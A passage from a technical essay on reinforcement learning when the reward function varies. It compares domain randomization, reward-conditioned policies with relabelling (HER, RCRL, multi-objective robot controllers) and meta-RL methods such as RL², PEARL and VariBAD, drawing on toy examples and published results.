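Randomizing the reward causes no such error. If the bridge always works and the parcel is worth 1 on half the days and 0 on the others, the trip is worth 0.5 on average, the same as if the parcel were always worth 0.5.

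The algebra shows where the difference comes from. For a fixed policy $\pi$, with $T^{\pi}$ the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, Ramachandran and Amir write the values of all states as

$$V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1} r = r + \gamma T^{\pi} r + \gamma^2 (T^{\pi})^2 r + \cdots$$

The reward appears once in each term of the expected return, so replacing $r$ with its average leaves the expected return unchanged. Replacing the transition probabilities with their averages can change it, because they are multiplied together, once for every step into the future, and the average of a square is generally not the square of the average. In the bridge example, the average of the square is one half and the square of the average is one quarter.

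Memory helps here, as it did in the corridor. After finding the bridge up once, a robot with memory can go for the nearby parcel, whereas a robot trained on the averaged bridge would have reason to try the bridge again.

### Rewards that depend on the physics

The theorem assumes that the dynamics do not depend on which reward is drawn. When one hidden quantity affects both, a policy can infer its reward from the dynamics it observes, and experiments have studied this case.

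*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) has two such tasks. In Kuka Sorting, a simulated industrial arm moves an object whose mass changes from episode to episode, and must put heavier objects on the left and lighter ones on the right. In Pointmass, motor strength varies and determines where the target is. The agent does not observe the mass or the motor strength. Three more tasks vary only the physics, such as the friction under a walking robot, and keep the reward fixed.

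PrivilegedDreamer starts from DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It adds a recurrent network that estimates the hidden quantity from recent states and actions, and passes the estimate to the model and the policy. The estimator learns from the true values, which the simulator provides during training. The comparison methods were DreamerV2 itself, which has memory but no explicit estimate; RMA, which estimates the hidden quantity differently; and two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. All of them trained for 2 million steps on the randomized tasks. The scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

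| Method | Kuka Sorting | Pointmass |
|---|---|---|
| PrivilegedDreamer | 555 ± 26 | 670 ± 14 |
| DreamerV2 | 168 ± 33 | 488 ± 4 |
| PPO | 230 ± 181 | 546 ± 72 |
| SAC | 75 ± 88 | 393 ± 210 |
| RMA | 82 ± 417 | 545 ± 358 |

On the two tasks with hidden rewards, Kuka Sorting and Pointmass, PrivilegedDreamer beat the best of the other four methods by 325 and 124 points. Byrd and colleagues report that it was the only method that did appreciably better than chance on these tasks. It led by about 50 points on the walking and pendulum tasks, where only the physics varied, and lost to SAC on a ball-throwing task, 789 to 946.

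I think the poor scores of PPO and RMA are weak evidence, because Byrd and colleagues believe both needed more than 2 million steps. DreamerV2 is the more informative comparison, because it has memory and did well at walking.

DreamerV2's history contained the evidence about the mass, but it still didn't learn to sort. Training it to predict the hidden quantity and passing that prediction to the policy, without the separate estimator, raised its sorting score only to 181.

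### Caring about the worst case

The theorem is about average return. Someone who weighs bad outcomes more heavily than good ones will want to optimize a different objective, for which the mean reward is not enough.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximize a mixture:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[J_r(\pi)\right] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\left[J_r(\pi)\right].$$

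CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the policy's average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of reward functions, such as the worst 5%. With $\lambda = 1$, the method is ordinary training on the mean reward, and smaller values give extra weight to the reward functions under which the current policy does badly. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proposed the same objective for small problems with known dynamics.

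In one of their tests, a simulated robot has to reach a goal with a grey region in the way. Entering the region has a 70% chance of earning a bonus of 40 or 50, but a 5% chance of a 500 penalty. The mean reward is +5, so the policy optimized for it drives straight through. At $\lambda = 0.45$ the robot partly avoids the region, and at low values it takes a long detour. At $\lambda = 0$ training became unstable, and the policy had worse average and worst-case returns than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$.

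Hedging can also improve performance under the true reward. In another test, a robot had to learn from three comparisons between human-driven runs that it should pick up trash and stay out of a grey border. The policy for the mean reward picked up 1.6 pieces per episode, because the mean reward for being in the white area was about as high as for collecting trash. The risk-averse policy picked up 8.4. Javed and colleagues report the best value of $\lambda$ they tried, which favours their method somewhat, but the difference is large. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the mean-reward policy is guaranteed to be best only on average over all the rewards that fit the evidence, and the test used just one of them.

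Ollivier considers a penalty on the variance of the return across reward functions. If the rewards at different states are independent, the penalty favours policies that spread their time across states. For example, suppose there are four states whose rewards each have variance 1. The average reward per step has variance 1 if the policy stays in one state, and 1/4 if it divides its time equally among all four.

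All of these policies are still hedges. In the three-door example, each uninformed policy's returns under A and B form a point in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). Changing the objective can only select a different point in that triangle, and the informed policy's returns, (1, 1), lie outside it.

### Randomized rewards, separate policies

Randomizing the reward is useful even without conditioning the policy on it, if each reward gets its own policy. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to find strategies that ordinary training misses. Its simplest example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare gets 3 and the other gets −10.

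Hunting the stag together and taking the hare together are both stable outcomes, since neither hunter gains by switching alone. But with these payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above 11/12. Two policies that start from random probabilities and improve step by step therefore usually end up taking the hare. Tang and colleagues' bound limits their chance of learning to hunt the stag to 16%, or to 2% if a lone stag hunter loses 100.

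The method draws several random payoff tables, trains a pair of policies on each, tests every pair in the original game, and keeps the best, training it further there if needed. Cooperation is easy to learn in some of the random games, so with $N$ tables the method finds the stag outcome with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, which is over 99% for ten tables, however large the penalty in the original game.

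Each policy trains on one fixed reward from start to finish, so no averaging takes place. In larger games, including a version of the online game Agar.io, Tang and colleagues kept the events that earn reward and randomized only how much each was worth. This produced cooperative strategies that standard training had not found, even with added exploration. They then trained another agent against opponents drawn at random from the trained policies. That agent had memory but was not told which opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from how the opponent played.

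## Giving the policy a description of the reward

The simplest remedy for a policy that lacks information about the current reward function is to add a description of that function to its input. The policy is then called reward-conditioned. In the three-door example, adding the letter A or B to identify the reward raises the policy's best return from 0.6 to 1.

### One larger task

Let $\psi$ be the numbers that distinguish one reward function from another in some family, such as a target speed or the price of effort, and write $r_\psi$ for the reward function they pick out. Adding $\psi$ to the state gives a new MDP whose states are pairs $(s, \psi)$:

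$$\tilde P\big((s',\psi') \mid (s,\psi), a\big) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\psi' = \psi], \qquad \tilde r\big((s,\psi),a\big) = r_\psi(s,a).$$

Actions change $s$ as usual but never change $\psi$. The larger MDP has a single reward function, $\tilde r$, so it has an optimal policy in the ordinary sense, $\pi^*(a \mid s, \psi)$. Because $\psi$ is fixed within each episode, the policy's behaviour under one reward does not affect its return under the others, so it can be optimal for every reward in the family at once. The mean-reward theorem does not apply, because it requires the occupancy measure to be the same under every reward, and here the measure varies with $\psi$.

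Irpan and Song describe the general method of giving a policy its task parameters, and call it "conceptual but impractical". That criticism is fair for physics, because nobody can directly observe the friction of a real floor, but it mostly doesn't apply to rewards, because the designer chose the reward and can give the policy a description of it.

Conditioning also changes the role of the probabilities. If reward A came up in 90% of episodes, the best uninformed agent would switch from the middle door to the left one. The best informed policy is the same whatever the odds, as long as both rewards sometimes occur. (In practice the odds still matter somewhat, since they decide where a network of limited size spends its training.)

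Training still has to find the optimal policy. One policy for many rewards can take less training than a separate policy for each, because a network carries over what it learned under one $\psi$ to similar ones, and because one recorded transition can be reused for many values of $\psi$. An agent that kept a separate table entry for every pair $(s, \psi)$ and did not reuse transitions would have to learn each reward from scratch, so one policy for a hundred rewards would take as much training as a hundred policies.

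### From goals to relabelled experience

Early work described rewards by goals. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) treated a goal $g$ as a state to reach, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and trained a single function $V(s, g)$ instead of one value function per goal. Neighbouring goals have similar values, as neighbouring states do, so a network can estimate values for goals it was not trained on.

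They tested this on small grid mazes. In one test, policies trained on a random half of the possible goals did usefully well on the other half. In a harder test, they trained the network only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could still direct the agent to goals in the fourth. This worked because the network described goals and states with the same features, and its training had included states in the fourth room as starting points. They gave the network the correct values in these tests, so the results show how well a network generalizes over goals, not how hard it is to learn from rewards.

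Learning from rewards is hard when the reward changes only once the agent reaches its goal. For example, suppose an agent must set $n$ switches to match a random target pattern, flipping one switch per action and receiving −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 50 switches there are about $10^{15}$ patterns, so an agent that starts by acting randomly will almost never see a reward other than −1.

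*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solved this by changing the goal after the episode. An episode that aimed at pattern $g$ and ended at pattern $s_T$ fails for $g$, but it shows how to reach $s_T$. The method stores each transition twice, once with the original goal and once with $s_T$ as the goal, and recomputes the reward for the second copy. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the problem for up to 13 switches without the extra copies and easily for up to 50 with them. The same method taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the policies also worked on the real arm.

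This is relabelling: computing what a stored transition would have earned under another reward function, and training on it. It works because the reward function doesn't enter into how the world moves. Write $Q(s,a,\psi)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. From a stored transition $(s, a, s')$, the algorithm trains $Q$ towards the target

$$r_\psi(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', \psi).$$

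Only $s'$ in this target came from the environment, and it would have been just as likely under any other $\psi$. The rest can be calculated, so a single transition yields a correct training target for every reward function whose formula the designer can evaluate.

Logged experience can't be reused in the same way when the physics changes. In the corridor from earlier, suppose the log contains the entry "cell 5, pressed right, now in cell 6", recorded with normal controls. If the goal moves from the right end to the left end, the entry is still true and only its reward changes. But if the controls are reversed, the entry is false, because pressing right would have led to cell 4. The designer could go back to cell 5 in the simulator and press right again, but that would be new experience, and it isn't possible with recordings from a real robot. Reweighting the old transition by how much its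 probability has changed requires knowing that probability under both the old and the new physics, and here the weight would be zero.

Relabelling requires the designer to know the reward formula and to have recorded all its inputs, which rules out, for example, a reward that is a person's verdict on each episode. It also requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from another policy's actions.

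### Commands and weights

Walking robots use reward conditioning routinely, usually without calling it that. A typical reward for a four-legged robot contains the term

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v^{\mathrm{cmd}} \rVert^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $v$ is the robot's horizontal velocity, $v^{\mathrm{cmd}}$ is the velocity the operator asked for, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls off. The same step earns a different reward when the command changes, so drawing a random command means drawing a random reward function. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), the simulator draws each robot's command uniformly from a range, holds it for the episode and passes it to the policy. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) draws a new command every 10 seconds while also varying the friction between 0.6 and 1.4. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion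 with Compliant Feet* (2026), the velocity reward sits beside a table of randomized physics, with up to 3 kg of extra body mass and friction from 0.1 to 3.0. So one training loop often randomizes physics and reward together.

A policy can be given preference weights as well as commands that tell it what to do. The weights set how much each part of the job matters. Most robot rewards are weighted sums of terms for accuracy, smoothness, energy and so on, and the designer has to fix the weights before training and train again if they turn out to be bad. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the terms separate in a vector $\mathbf r$ and treats the weights $\mathbf w$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, as the description of the task. The reward is $\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf r$, and because averages and sums are linear, the return under any weighting is $\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf J(\pi)$,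 where $\mathbf J(\pi)$ is the vector of separate returns.

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller for simulated characters and a robot to imitate recorded human movement. The reward has seven terms. Each training episode uses a new set of weights, drawn uniformly from all the allowed sets, and the policy receives these weights as input. After training, the researchers adjusted the weights by hand until the robot could perform highly dynamic motions. This was necessary because the best weights in simulation are rarely the best on hardware, where smoothness typically has to count for much more.

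Not every reward term should be adjustable by the operator. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator of a four-legged robot adjust the weights of only three objectives: following the command, keeping the body stable and saving energy. The weights on contact timing, posture and similar terms stay fixed, because those terms are there to make walking possible and an operator has no reason to sacrifice them. Under difficult test conditions, the robot fell in 6% of trials with this design and in up to 21.8% with the alternatives.

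They then tried 100 random weightings in simulation, and 67 of the resulting behaviours were non-dominated, meaning that no other behaviour in the set was at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, they again changed only the weights and ran five trials per setting. Compared with balanced weights, the largest reductions were 59.0% in peak body tilt, 38.7% in position error and 30.4% in energy use. This is good evidence that the weights control the behaviour. But for each of the other 33 weightings in simulation, a different weighting was at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one, so the trained policy falls short of the theoretical optimum $\pi^*(a \mid s, \psi)$.

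Weights also change how the designer has to measure progress. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot carries a loose stack of objects, with one weight for moving and one for protecting the load. Robot training programs often make the terrain harder when the robot travels far and easier when it doesn't. With most of the weight on the load, the robot travels a shorter distance to protect it, and such a program would count that as failure and lower the difficulty. The range-widening methods for domain randomization rely on similar success scores, so they would need a separate threshold for each weighting.

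In the doors example, weighting reward A by $w$ and reward B by $1-w$ gives each door the same value as it has for an agent that believes A applies with probability $w$. A policy trained on all weightings therefore includes the best uninformed policy for every value of $w$, and the operator can get it by entering the probabilities as weights.

A policy that handles every weighting of the objectives in one environment may not do so in others. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested eight multi-objective algorithms on six families of environments, varying mainly the physics and the starting layout, and found that the algorithms had limited ability to generalize.

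### Reward-conditioned RL in detail

The projects above mostly train with PPO, which learns only from experience that the current policy has just collected. They can't relabel, so each weighting or command needs fresh experience. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL), combine conditioning with relabelling, and for a surprising purpose. Their agent has one job, defined by a nominal reward $\psi^*$, and they ask whether it gets better at that job by also learning from rewards nobody asked for. Training repeats these steps:

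1. The agent acts in the environment with $\psi^*$ as its input.
2. The program stores each transition with the separate components of its reward, such as forward progress and effort, and not only the total.
3. The program samples a batch of stored transitions.
4. For each transition it draws a reward specification, which is $\psi^*$ with probability one half and an alternative otherwise.
5. It recomputes each reward from the stored components, and updates the networks with the drawn specification as input.

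About half of each batch is therefore ordinary training and half is relabelled. The main way to make alternative reward functions is to multiply each coefficient of the nominal reward by its own random factor between 0.25 and 4. For example, if the nominal reward is speed minus 0.1 times effort, a stored step with forward speed 4 and effort 2 has a reward of 3.8. With factors of 0.5 for speed and 4 for effort, the reward for the same step is 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. The factors are always positive, so effort is always penalised. The other way is to borrow reward functions from different tasks for the same body. When a simulated dog is learning to run, for instance, its steps are also relabelled with the rewards they would have received for standing, walking and trotting.

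Nauman and colleagues added the first version to SimbaV2, a strong existing agent, and ran it ten times on each of 23 simulated control tasks. The final score and the average score over training, both measured by the nominal reward alone, rose by about 10% with no additional experience. On nine tasks where the agent works from camera images, and with a different base agent, the same two measures rose by 10% and 17%. A network with 0.3 million parameters showed no gain, while one with 2.5 million showed a clear gain, presumably because the network has to represent many value functions at once.

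On eight humanoid tasks, an alternative reward tended to help more the less it correlated with the nominal reward (the correlation between similarity and benefit was −0.41). The effect of adding a single reward ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. The benefit was smaller when the agent also acted on the alternative rewards instead of only learning from them, but that agent still did slightly better than plain SimbaV2.

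The most relevant experiment is by Nauman and colleagues, who kept the rewards and training data the same on 18 tasks and changed only how the agent was told which reward applied. They compared a list with a 1 in the position of the current reward, a learned code for each reward, a separate output for each reward, and no information. The first three performed about equally well, but performance dropped significantly with no information. We would expect this from the mean-reward theorem, because an agent that gets different rewards for the same step and can't tell which one applies learns the value of their average.

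### Steering and transfer

A reward-conditioned agent can also switch rewards after training. Nauman and colleagues evaluated agents under altered rewards on three tasks, for example scoring a simulated cheetah on matching specific speeds from 0 to 12 instead of on running as fast as it could. The average score on the altered rewards rose from 0.26 for an ordinary agent to 0.58, close to that of an agent trained on all of them with three times as much experience. They call this zero-shot, which is accurate in that nothing is trained at test time. However, the altered rewards had been used for relabelling during training, so the result shows that the policy can follow rewards from a known list, but not that it can handle a reward it has never trained on.

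Another comparison includes preference-conditioned control (PCC), which relabels in the same way but also collects experience under the alternative rewards. Each entry gives the score on the nominal reward, then on the alternatives, averaged over 500,000 training steps.

| Simulated body | Ordinary agent | RCRL | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 790 / 240 | 828 / 633 | 807 / 797 |
| Dog | 420 / 162 | 441 / 324 | 238 / 230 |
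| Humanoid | 99 / 48 | 154 / 130 | 138 / 136 |

PCC does better on the alternative rewards for the walker, which is expected because it trains on them. For the dog, it does worse on both measures, possibly because the dog is so hard to control that an agent spreading a small training budget over many rewards becomes competent at none of them.

Nauman and colleagues also tested whether RCRL gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. They trained agents on each of eight humanoid tasks for a million steps, then fine-tuned them on each of the other seven for 500,000. Excluding two pairs of tasks with identical rewards, RCRL outperformed the ordinary agent on 74% of pairs, with an average gain of 5% and a range from −12% to 25%. The average gain is modest, given that the RCRL agents had been learning from the target tasks' rewards throughout the initial training. Some tasks also differed in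 their surroundings, such as poles to walk between, which the policy could not observe.

### The "one more parameter" objection

A sceptic could say that this is still domain randomization and needs no new name. The domain-randomization loop begins by drawing a list of parameters. On this view, if that list includes the reward's parameters and the policy receives them as input, domain randomization handles new rewards.

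Formally, the sceptic is right. The trick that Irpan and Song describe works for physics, observations and rewards alike, and training loops for walking robots do sample friction and commands side by side. Whether the result still counts as "domain randomization" depends on the definition. Mehta and colleagues' definition holds the reward fixed, but someone else's might not.

However, the sceptic's version generalises across rewards only because it gives the policy an extra input, a description of the reward. Domain randomization usually hides the varying parameter, which works because the network can ignore a texture and infer friction from how things move. If the designer hides the reward too, the best possible result is the policy for the mean reward. So domain randomization handles varying rewards only if the policy is told the reward, and most people use domain randomization so that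 they don't have to tell the policy what varies.

Designers also randomize friction because its value will be unknown when the robot is deployed, whereas they randomize the reward because someone will know it by then and can describe it to the policy. Physics can be an input too. *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) conditions a walking policy on the robot's dynamics and trains it on randomized bodies, 50 for each of up to four reference models. This makes sense for masses and leg lengths, which an engineer can look up, but less sense for the properties of mud, which an engineer can't. Even for masses and leg lengths, the training program has to simulate each body separately, whereas it can reuse one recorded trajectory for every reward.

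According to Nauman and colleagues, domain randomization typically teaches an agent to be invariant to whatever varies, whereas RCRL makes its behaviour depend on it. This describes randomized textures well but is less accurate for physics, because a recurrent policy that identifies the friction and adjusts its push is not invariant to friction. For any varying parameter, it is better to ask whether the right action depends on it and, if so, how the policy is supposed to get the parameter's value.

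### Limits

A reward-conditioned policy can only follow requests that its reward parameters can express. A robot that accepts velocity commands can't be told to sit down, because no velocity corresponds to sitting. RCRL's random factors never change a sign, so they can't turn a reward for running forward into one for running backward.

The form of the input can restrict the policy even more than the family of rewards does. In the SimbaV2 experiments, the program drew 1,024 sets of factors at the start and learned a separate code for each. A new set has no code, even if it lies between two old ones, so the agent is in the same position as one given an unfamiliar task number. The version for camera images takes the factors themselves as input, so it can at least accept a new combination. Some newer methods replace the hand-picked parameters with an encoder that accepts any reward function.

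Weighted sums also fail to capture some preferences. If the middle door gave 0.4 instead of 0.6, no weighting would select it, because the better of the other two doors always scores at least 0.5. Yet a user who needs at least 0.3 on both A and B in every episode should open the middle door. That requirement is not a weighted sum, so even a policy that acts optimally for every weighting has no input that specifies it.

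Relabelling is also limited by the data, because it gives correct targets for the stored transitions but adds no new ones. In RCRL the agent acts only on its nominal reward, and it scores worse on rewards that differ more from that one. If an agent trained to run has never sat down, relabelling its experience with a reward for sitting gives zero on every transition. Hindsight experience replay avoids this problem by relabelling only with goals that the agent has already reached.

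## Inferring the reward from experience

A reward-conditioned policy needs a description of the reward, and sometimes nobody can provide one. The owner of a household robot, for example, may recognise a tidy room on sight without being able to write down what makes it tidy. The agent then has to infer the reward function while it acts, and whether it can depends on what it observes.

### What counts as evidence

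Every transition gives some evidence about the dynamics. In the corridor, one button press revealed whether the controls were reversed. Often the agent doesn't need to remember the transition. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small grid world, where the agent is pushed by a hidden wind whose direction and strength change from episode to episode. An agent that moves at random drifts downwind, so its position already gives some evidence about the wind.

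A perfect predictor of the next state would do 0.871 nats better if it were given the wind, averaged equally over all positions and winds (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The gain falls to 0.077 nats at the positions the agent actually reached, with each wind weighted by how likely it was to have brought the agent there, because the position already revealed most of this information. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps erased this record and raised the gain to 0.723 nats.

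The reward function never varies in that study. Changing it would not affect the path of an agent that moves at random, so the agent would have to infer the change from rewards it observes, an instruction, or a demonstration by someone who knows the task.

### Acting under a belief

Write $c$ for whatever is hidden and $p(c)$ for the probability of each possibility before the agent starts. Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief after $t$ steps, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

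$$b_t(c) \;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \underbrace{P^{c}(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}_{\text{dynamics}}\;\underbrace{\Pr(r_i\mid s_i,a_i,c)}_{\text{reward}}.$$

(This assumes that the starting state doesn't depend on $c$ and that the agent chooses its actions from its own history.)

If only the physics varies, the reward factors are the same for every $c$ and cancel, so the agent needs only states and actions to infer $c$. If only the reward function varies, the dynamics factors cancel, and an agent that doesn't observe rewards keeps its prior belief, $b_t(c) = p(c)$, however many steps it takes.

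The reward that the agent can expect for an action is the average over its current belief:

$$r_b(s,a) = \sum_c b(c)\, r^{c}(s,a).$$

With $b = p$ this is the mean reward from the earlier theorem. An agent that gets evidence also optimizes a mean reward, but that mean changes as the agent learns. The agent can plan for the change and accept a lower reward now to learn something that will raise its rewards later.

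The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this precise by treating the pair (state, belief) as the state. A policy that is optimal in this larger problem is called Bayes-optimal, and it explores only as far as exploring increases its return in the time available. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trace the idea to work on control theory from 1960. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) explain in *VariBAD* that computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable for all but the smallest problems, because the planner has to consider every belief the agent might hold.

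### The three doors over several tries

The door problem is small enough to solve. Suppose the same reward function, A or B, applies for $T$ tries in a row, and the agent observes each payoff. The agent's belief is a single number, the probability of A, which starts at one half.

Opening the middle door gives 0.6 under both reward functions, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. Opening the left door does. If it gives 1, the reward function is A and the agent keeps opening it, for a total of $T$. If it gives 0, the reward function is B and the agent switches to the right door, for a total of $T-1$. Exploring this way earns $T - 0.5$ on average, against $0.6T$ for always opening the middle door. It therefore earns less with one try (0.5 against 0.6) and more with two (1.5 against 1.2) or more. An agent that is going to explore should do it on the first try, since opening the middle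 door once before exploring lowers the average to $T - 0.9$.

If the agent doesn't observe its payoffs, its belief never moves, and the best it can do is $0.6T$.

| Tries | Told which reward applies | Observes its payoffs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 60 |

An agent that isn't told the reward function but observes its payoffs loses at most half a try's worth of reward in total, however many tries it makes. If it can't observe the payoffs, it loses 0.4 on every try.

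An agent may also first receive an instruction that identifies the right reward with probability $q$. If it follows the instruction and switches doors when it gets no reward, it earns $T - (1-q)$ on average. If it can't observe its rewards, following the instruction earns $qT$ on average. Even a fairly unreliable instruction therefore helps, but over a long run it doesn't replace observing the rewards.

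Many practical methods use posterior sampling instead of planning over beliefs. The agent draws one reward function from its belief, acts for an episode as though it were the true one, updates the belief and draws again. In the doors example, the agent draws A or B and opens that reward's best door. It earns $T - 0.5$ on average, which is less than the Bayes-optimal agent earns only when $T = 1$.

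Posterior sampling can also do badly. Suppose one of a hundred doors gives a reward, and a note on the wall shows which one but takes a try to read. A posterior sampler never reads the note, because it always acts as though it already knows the right door, so it needs about fifty tries on average to find it.

### Learning to infer: RL², PEARL and VariBAD

Meta-RL trains a network to do this inference instead of computing it. The method in Duan and colleagues' paper, RL², trains a recurrent network as follows:

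1. Draw an MDP from the task distribution.
2. Run several episodes in it. At every step, give the network the state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. Keep the network's memory from one episode to the next, and clear it only when a new MDP begins.
4. Adjust the weights with ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the total reward over all those episodes.

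This is the domain-randomization loop, except that the reward function is also sampled, the policy observes its rewards, and its memory persists across episodes. The loop does not explicitly compute a belief, but networks that use their memory as one get more reward, so training favours them.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, which are larger versions of the doors. Each arm gives a reward with an unknown probability, and since there is no state, only the reward can vary. With 10 tries and 5 arms, RL² earned 6.7 on average, about the same as the best hand-designed algorithms, while random choice earned 5.0. With 500 tries and 50 arms, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical near-optimal method. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so its memory was sufficient, and the reinforcement learning in step 4 had failed to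 find a solution that the network could represent.

On random MDPs in which both dynamics and rewards varied, RL² beat all the hand-designed algorithms with 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them) and fell slightly behind the best of them with 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). In a third test, the agent searched a maze for a target using camera images. Its successful searches took 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it had used what it learned, but it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. The maze figures come from the best of several training runs, which differed a lot.

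PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, separates inference from control. One network turns each transition (state, action, reward, next state) into a rough Gaussian estimate of the task vector $z$. Multiplying these Gaussians gives the belief about $z$, which narrows as transitions accumulate. An ordinary reward-conditioned policy takes as input a value of $z$ drawn from the belief and kept for a whole episode. This is called posterior sampling.

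The inference network learns from the value function's errors, so it keeps information that helps predict the return. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. Because PEARL can learn from stored experience, it needed 20 to 100 times fewer training steps than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100% higher in five of six task families.

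The randomness in $z$ mattered when rewards were rare. In one test, a point robot had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle and received a reward only when close to it. PEARL began to adapt after about five attempts. A version that always used its single best guess for $z$ could not solve the task, because it had no way to try different goals. Rakelly and colleagues made the test easier by supplying a more informative reward during training and the rare one only afterwards.

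VariBAD is designed for Bayes-optimal behaviour rather than posterior sampling. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a variance for a short vector. A second network, the decoder, uses that vector to predict the rewards and states of the whole run, including steps the agent has not taken yet. The decoder's prediction errors train the recurrent network. The policy receives the variance as well as the mean, so it can act differently when uncertainty is high. The decoder is not needed after training.

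Zintgraf and colleagues first tested variBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode on it matches an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD reached that level by the third episode and posterior sampling by the sixth. Each visit to an empty cell rules out only that cell, so learning is slower than in the corridor, where a single press revealed how the controls worked everywhere.

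| | RL² | PEARL | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the memory | States, actions, rewards, end-of-episode flags | Transitions with their rewards, in any order | States, actions, rewards |
| What trains the belief | Total reward over the trial | Errors in predicted value | Errors in predicted rewards and states |
| What the policy receives | The network's memory | One sampled task vector per episode | Mean and variance of the belief |

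### Varying the reward and varying the physics

Researchers have tested these methods on changes in the reward and changes in the dynamics, usually in separate task families. Five of the six families in Rakelly and colleagues' tests change only the reward, by requiring a simulated cheetah, ant or humanoid to run in a particular direction, at a particular speed or to a particular place. The sixth randomizes the body parameters of a walking robot that always has to go forwards. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), which studies tasks outside the training range, uses four families that change the direction, speed or goal and two that change the body mass.

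Zintgraf and colleagues compared the methods on three task families that varied the reward and one that varied a walker's physics. Only RL² and VariBAD adapted within the first 200-step episode, and VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy given the true task description. PEARL performed well only from the third episode. When the task was to run left, it sometimes ran right for the first two episodes because it had drawn the wrong $z$ and had to keep it until the episode ended.

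VariBAD did best when its decoder predicted only rewards, even on the walker, where the reward function was fixed and the physics varied. Zintgraf and colleagues don't explain this. The agent may have needed to learn little about the physics to walk well, as in Smirnov and colleagues' grid world, where the current state already contained most of the information a predictor needed.

The other difference is that RL²'s score on the speed task dropped when a new episode began. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that once the cheetah was running at the right speed, the network could infer the task from the cheetah's velocity instead of keeping it in memory. The reset would have erased that information by returning the velocity to nearly zero. So a state can carry evidence about the reward, but only because the agent's earlier actions responded to rewards it observed.

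In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that the order of the factors in the belief formula doesn't matter. Their network converts each transition, including its reward, into a vector and adds the vectors together. They prove that if the summed vector is large enough, it can support the optimal policy. They trained the network on two families of tasks that vary the reward (an ant's direction and a cheetah's speed) and two that vary the physics (the parameters of a walker and a hopper), with three runs of each. In both groups, it learned about as fast as a recurrent network and a transformer and reached similar final performance. The same memory design therefore works for both kinds of variation, as long as the transition includes the reward.

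A model can infer much about an environment's physics from observed states alone. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, on rules absent from its training. The training grid worlds had one unusual mechanism each, and the test worlds combined two. With its weights frozen, the model predicted the next state correctly 31.6% of the time without context and 69.3% of the time with a context of length 256 from the same world. On a moving point with unfamiliar force strengths, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 32.9%.

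The context did not improve every prediction. Under one unfamiliar rule, a gate blocked horizontal movement. The model's overall accuracy improved, but it got worse at predicting the moves the gate should have stopped, often predicting that the agent would pass through. These gains required no reward signal.

### What the agent needs at test time

Randomized training with memory does cover a changing reward function, provided that:

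1. the designer varies the reward function during training, over a range that includes rewards like the one the agent will meet;
2. the memory receives evidence about the reward, such as observed rewards, an instruction, a demonstration, or dynamics that are tied to the reward (as the object's mass was in the sorting task from the PrivilegedDreamer experiments);
3. the same kind of evidence is available after deployment;
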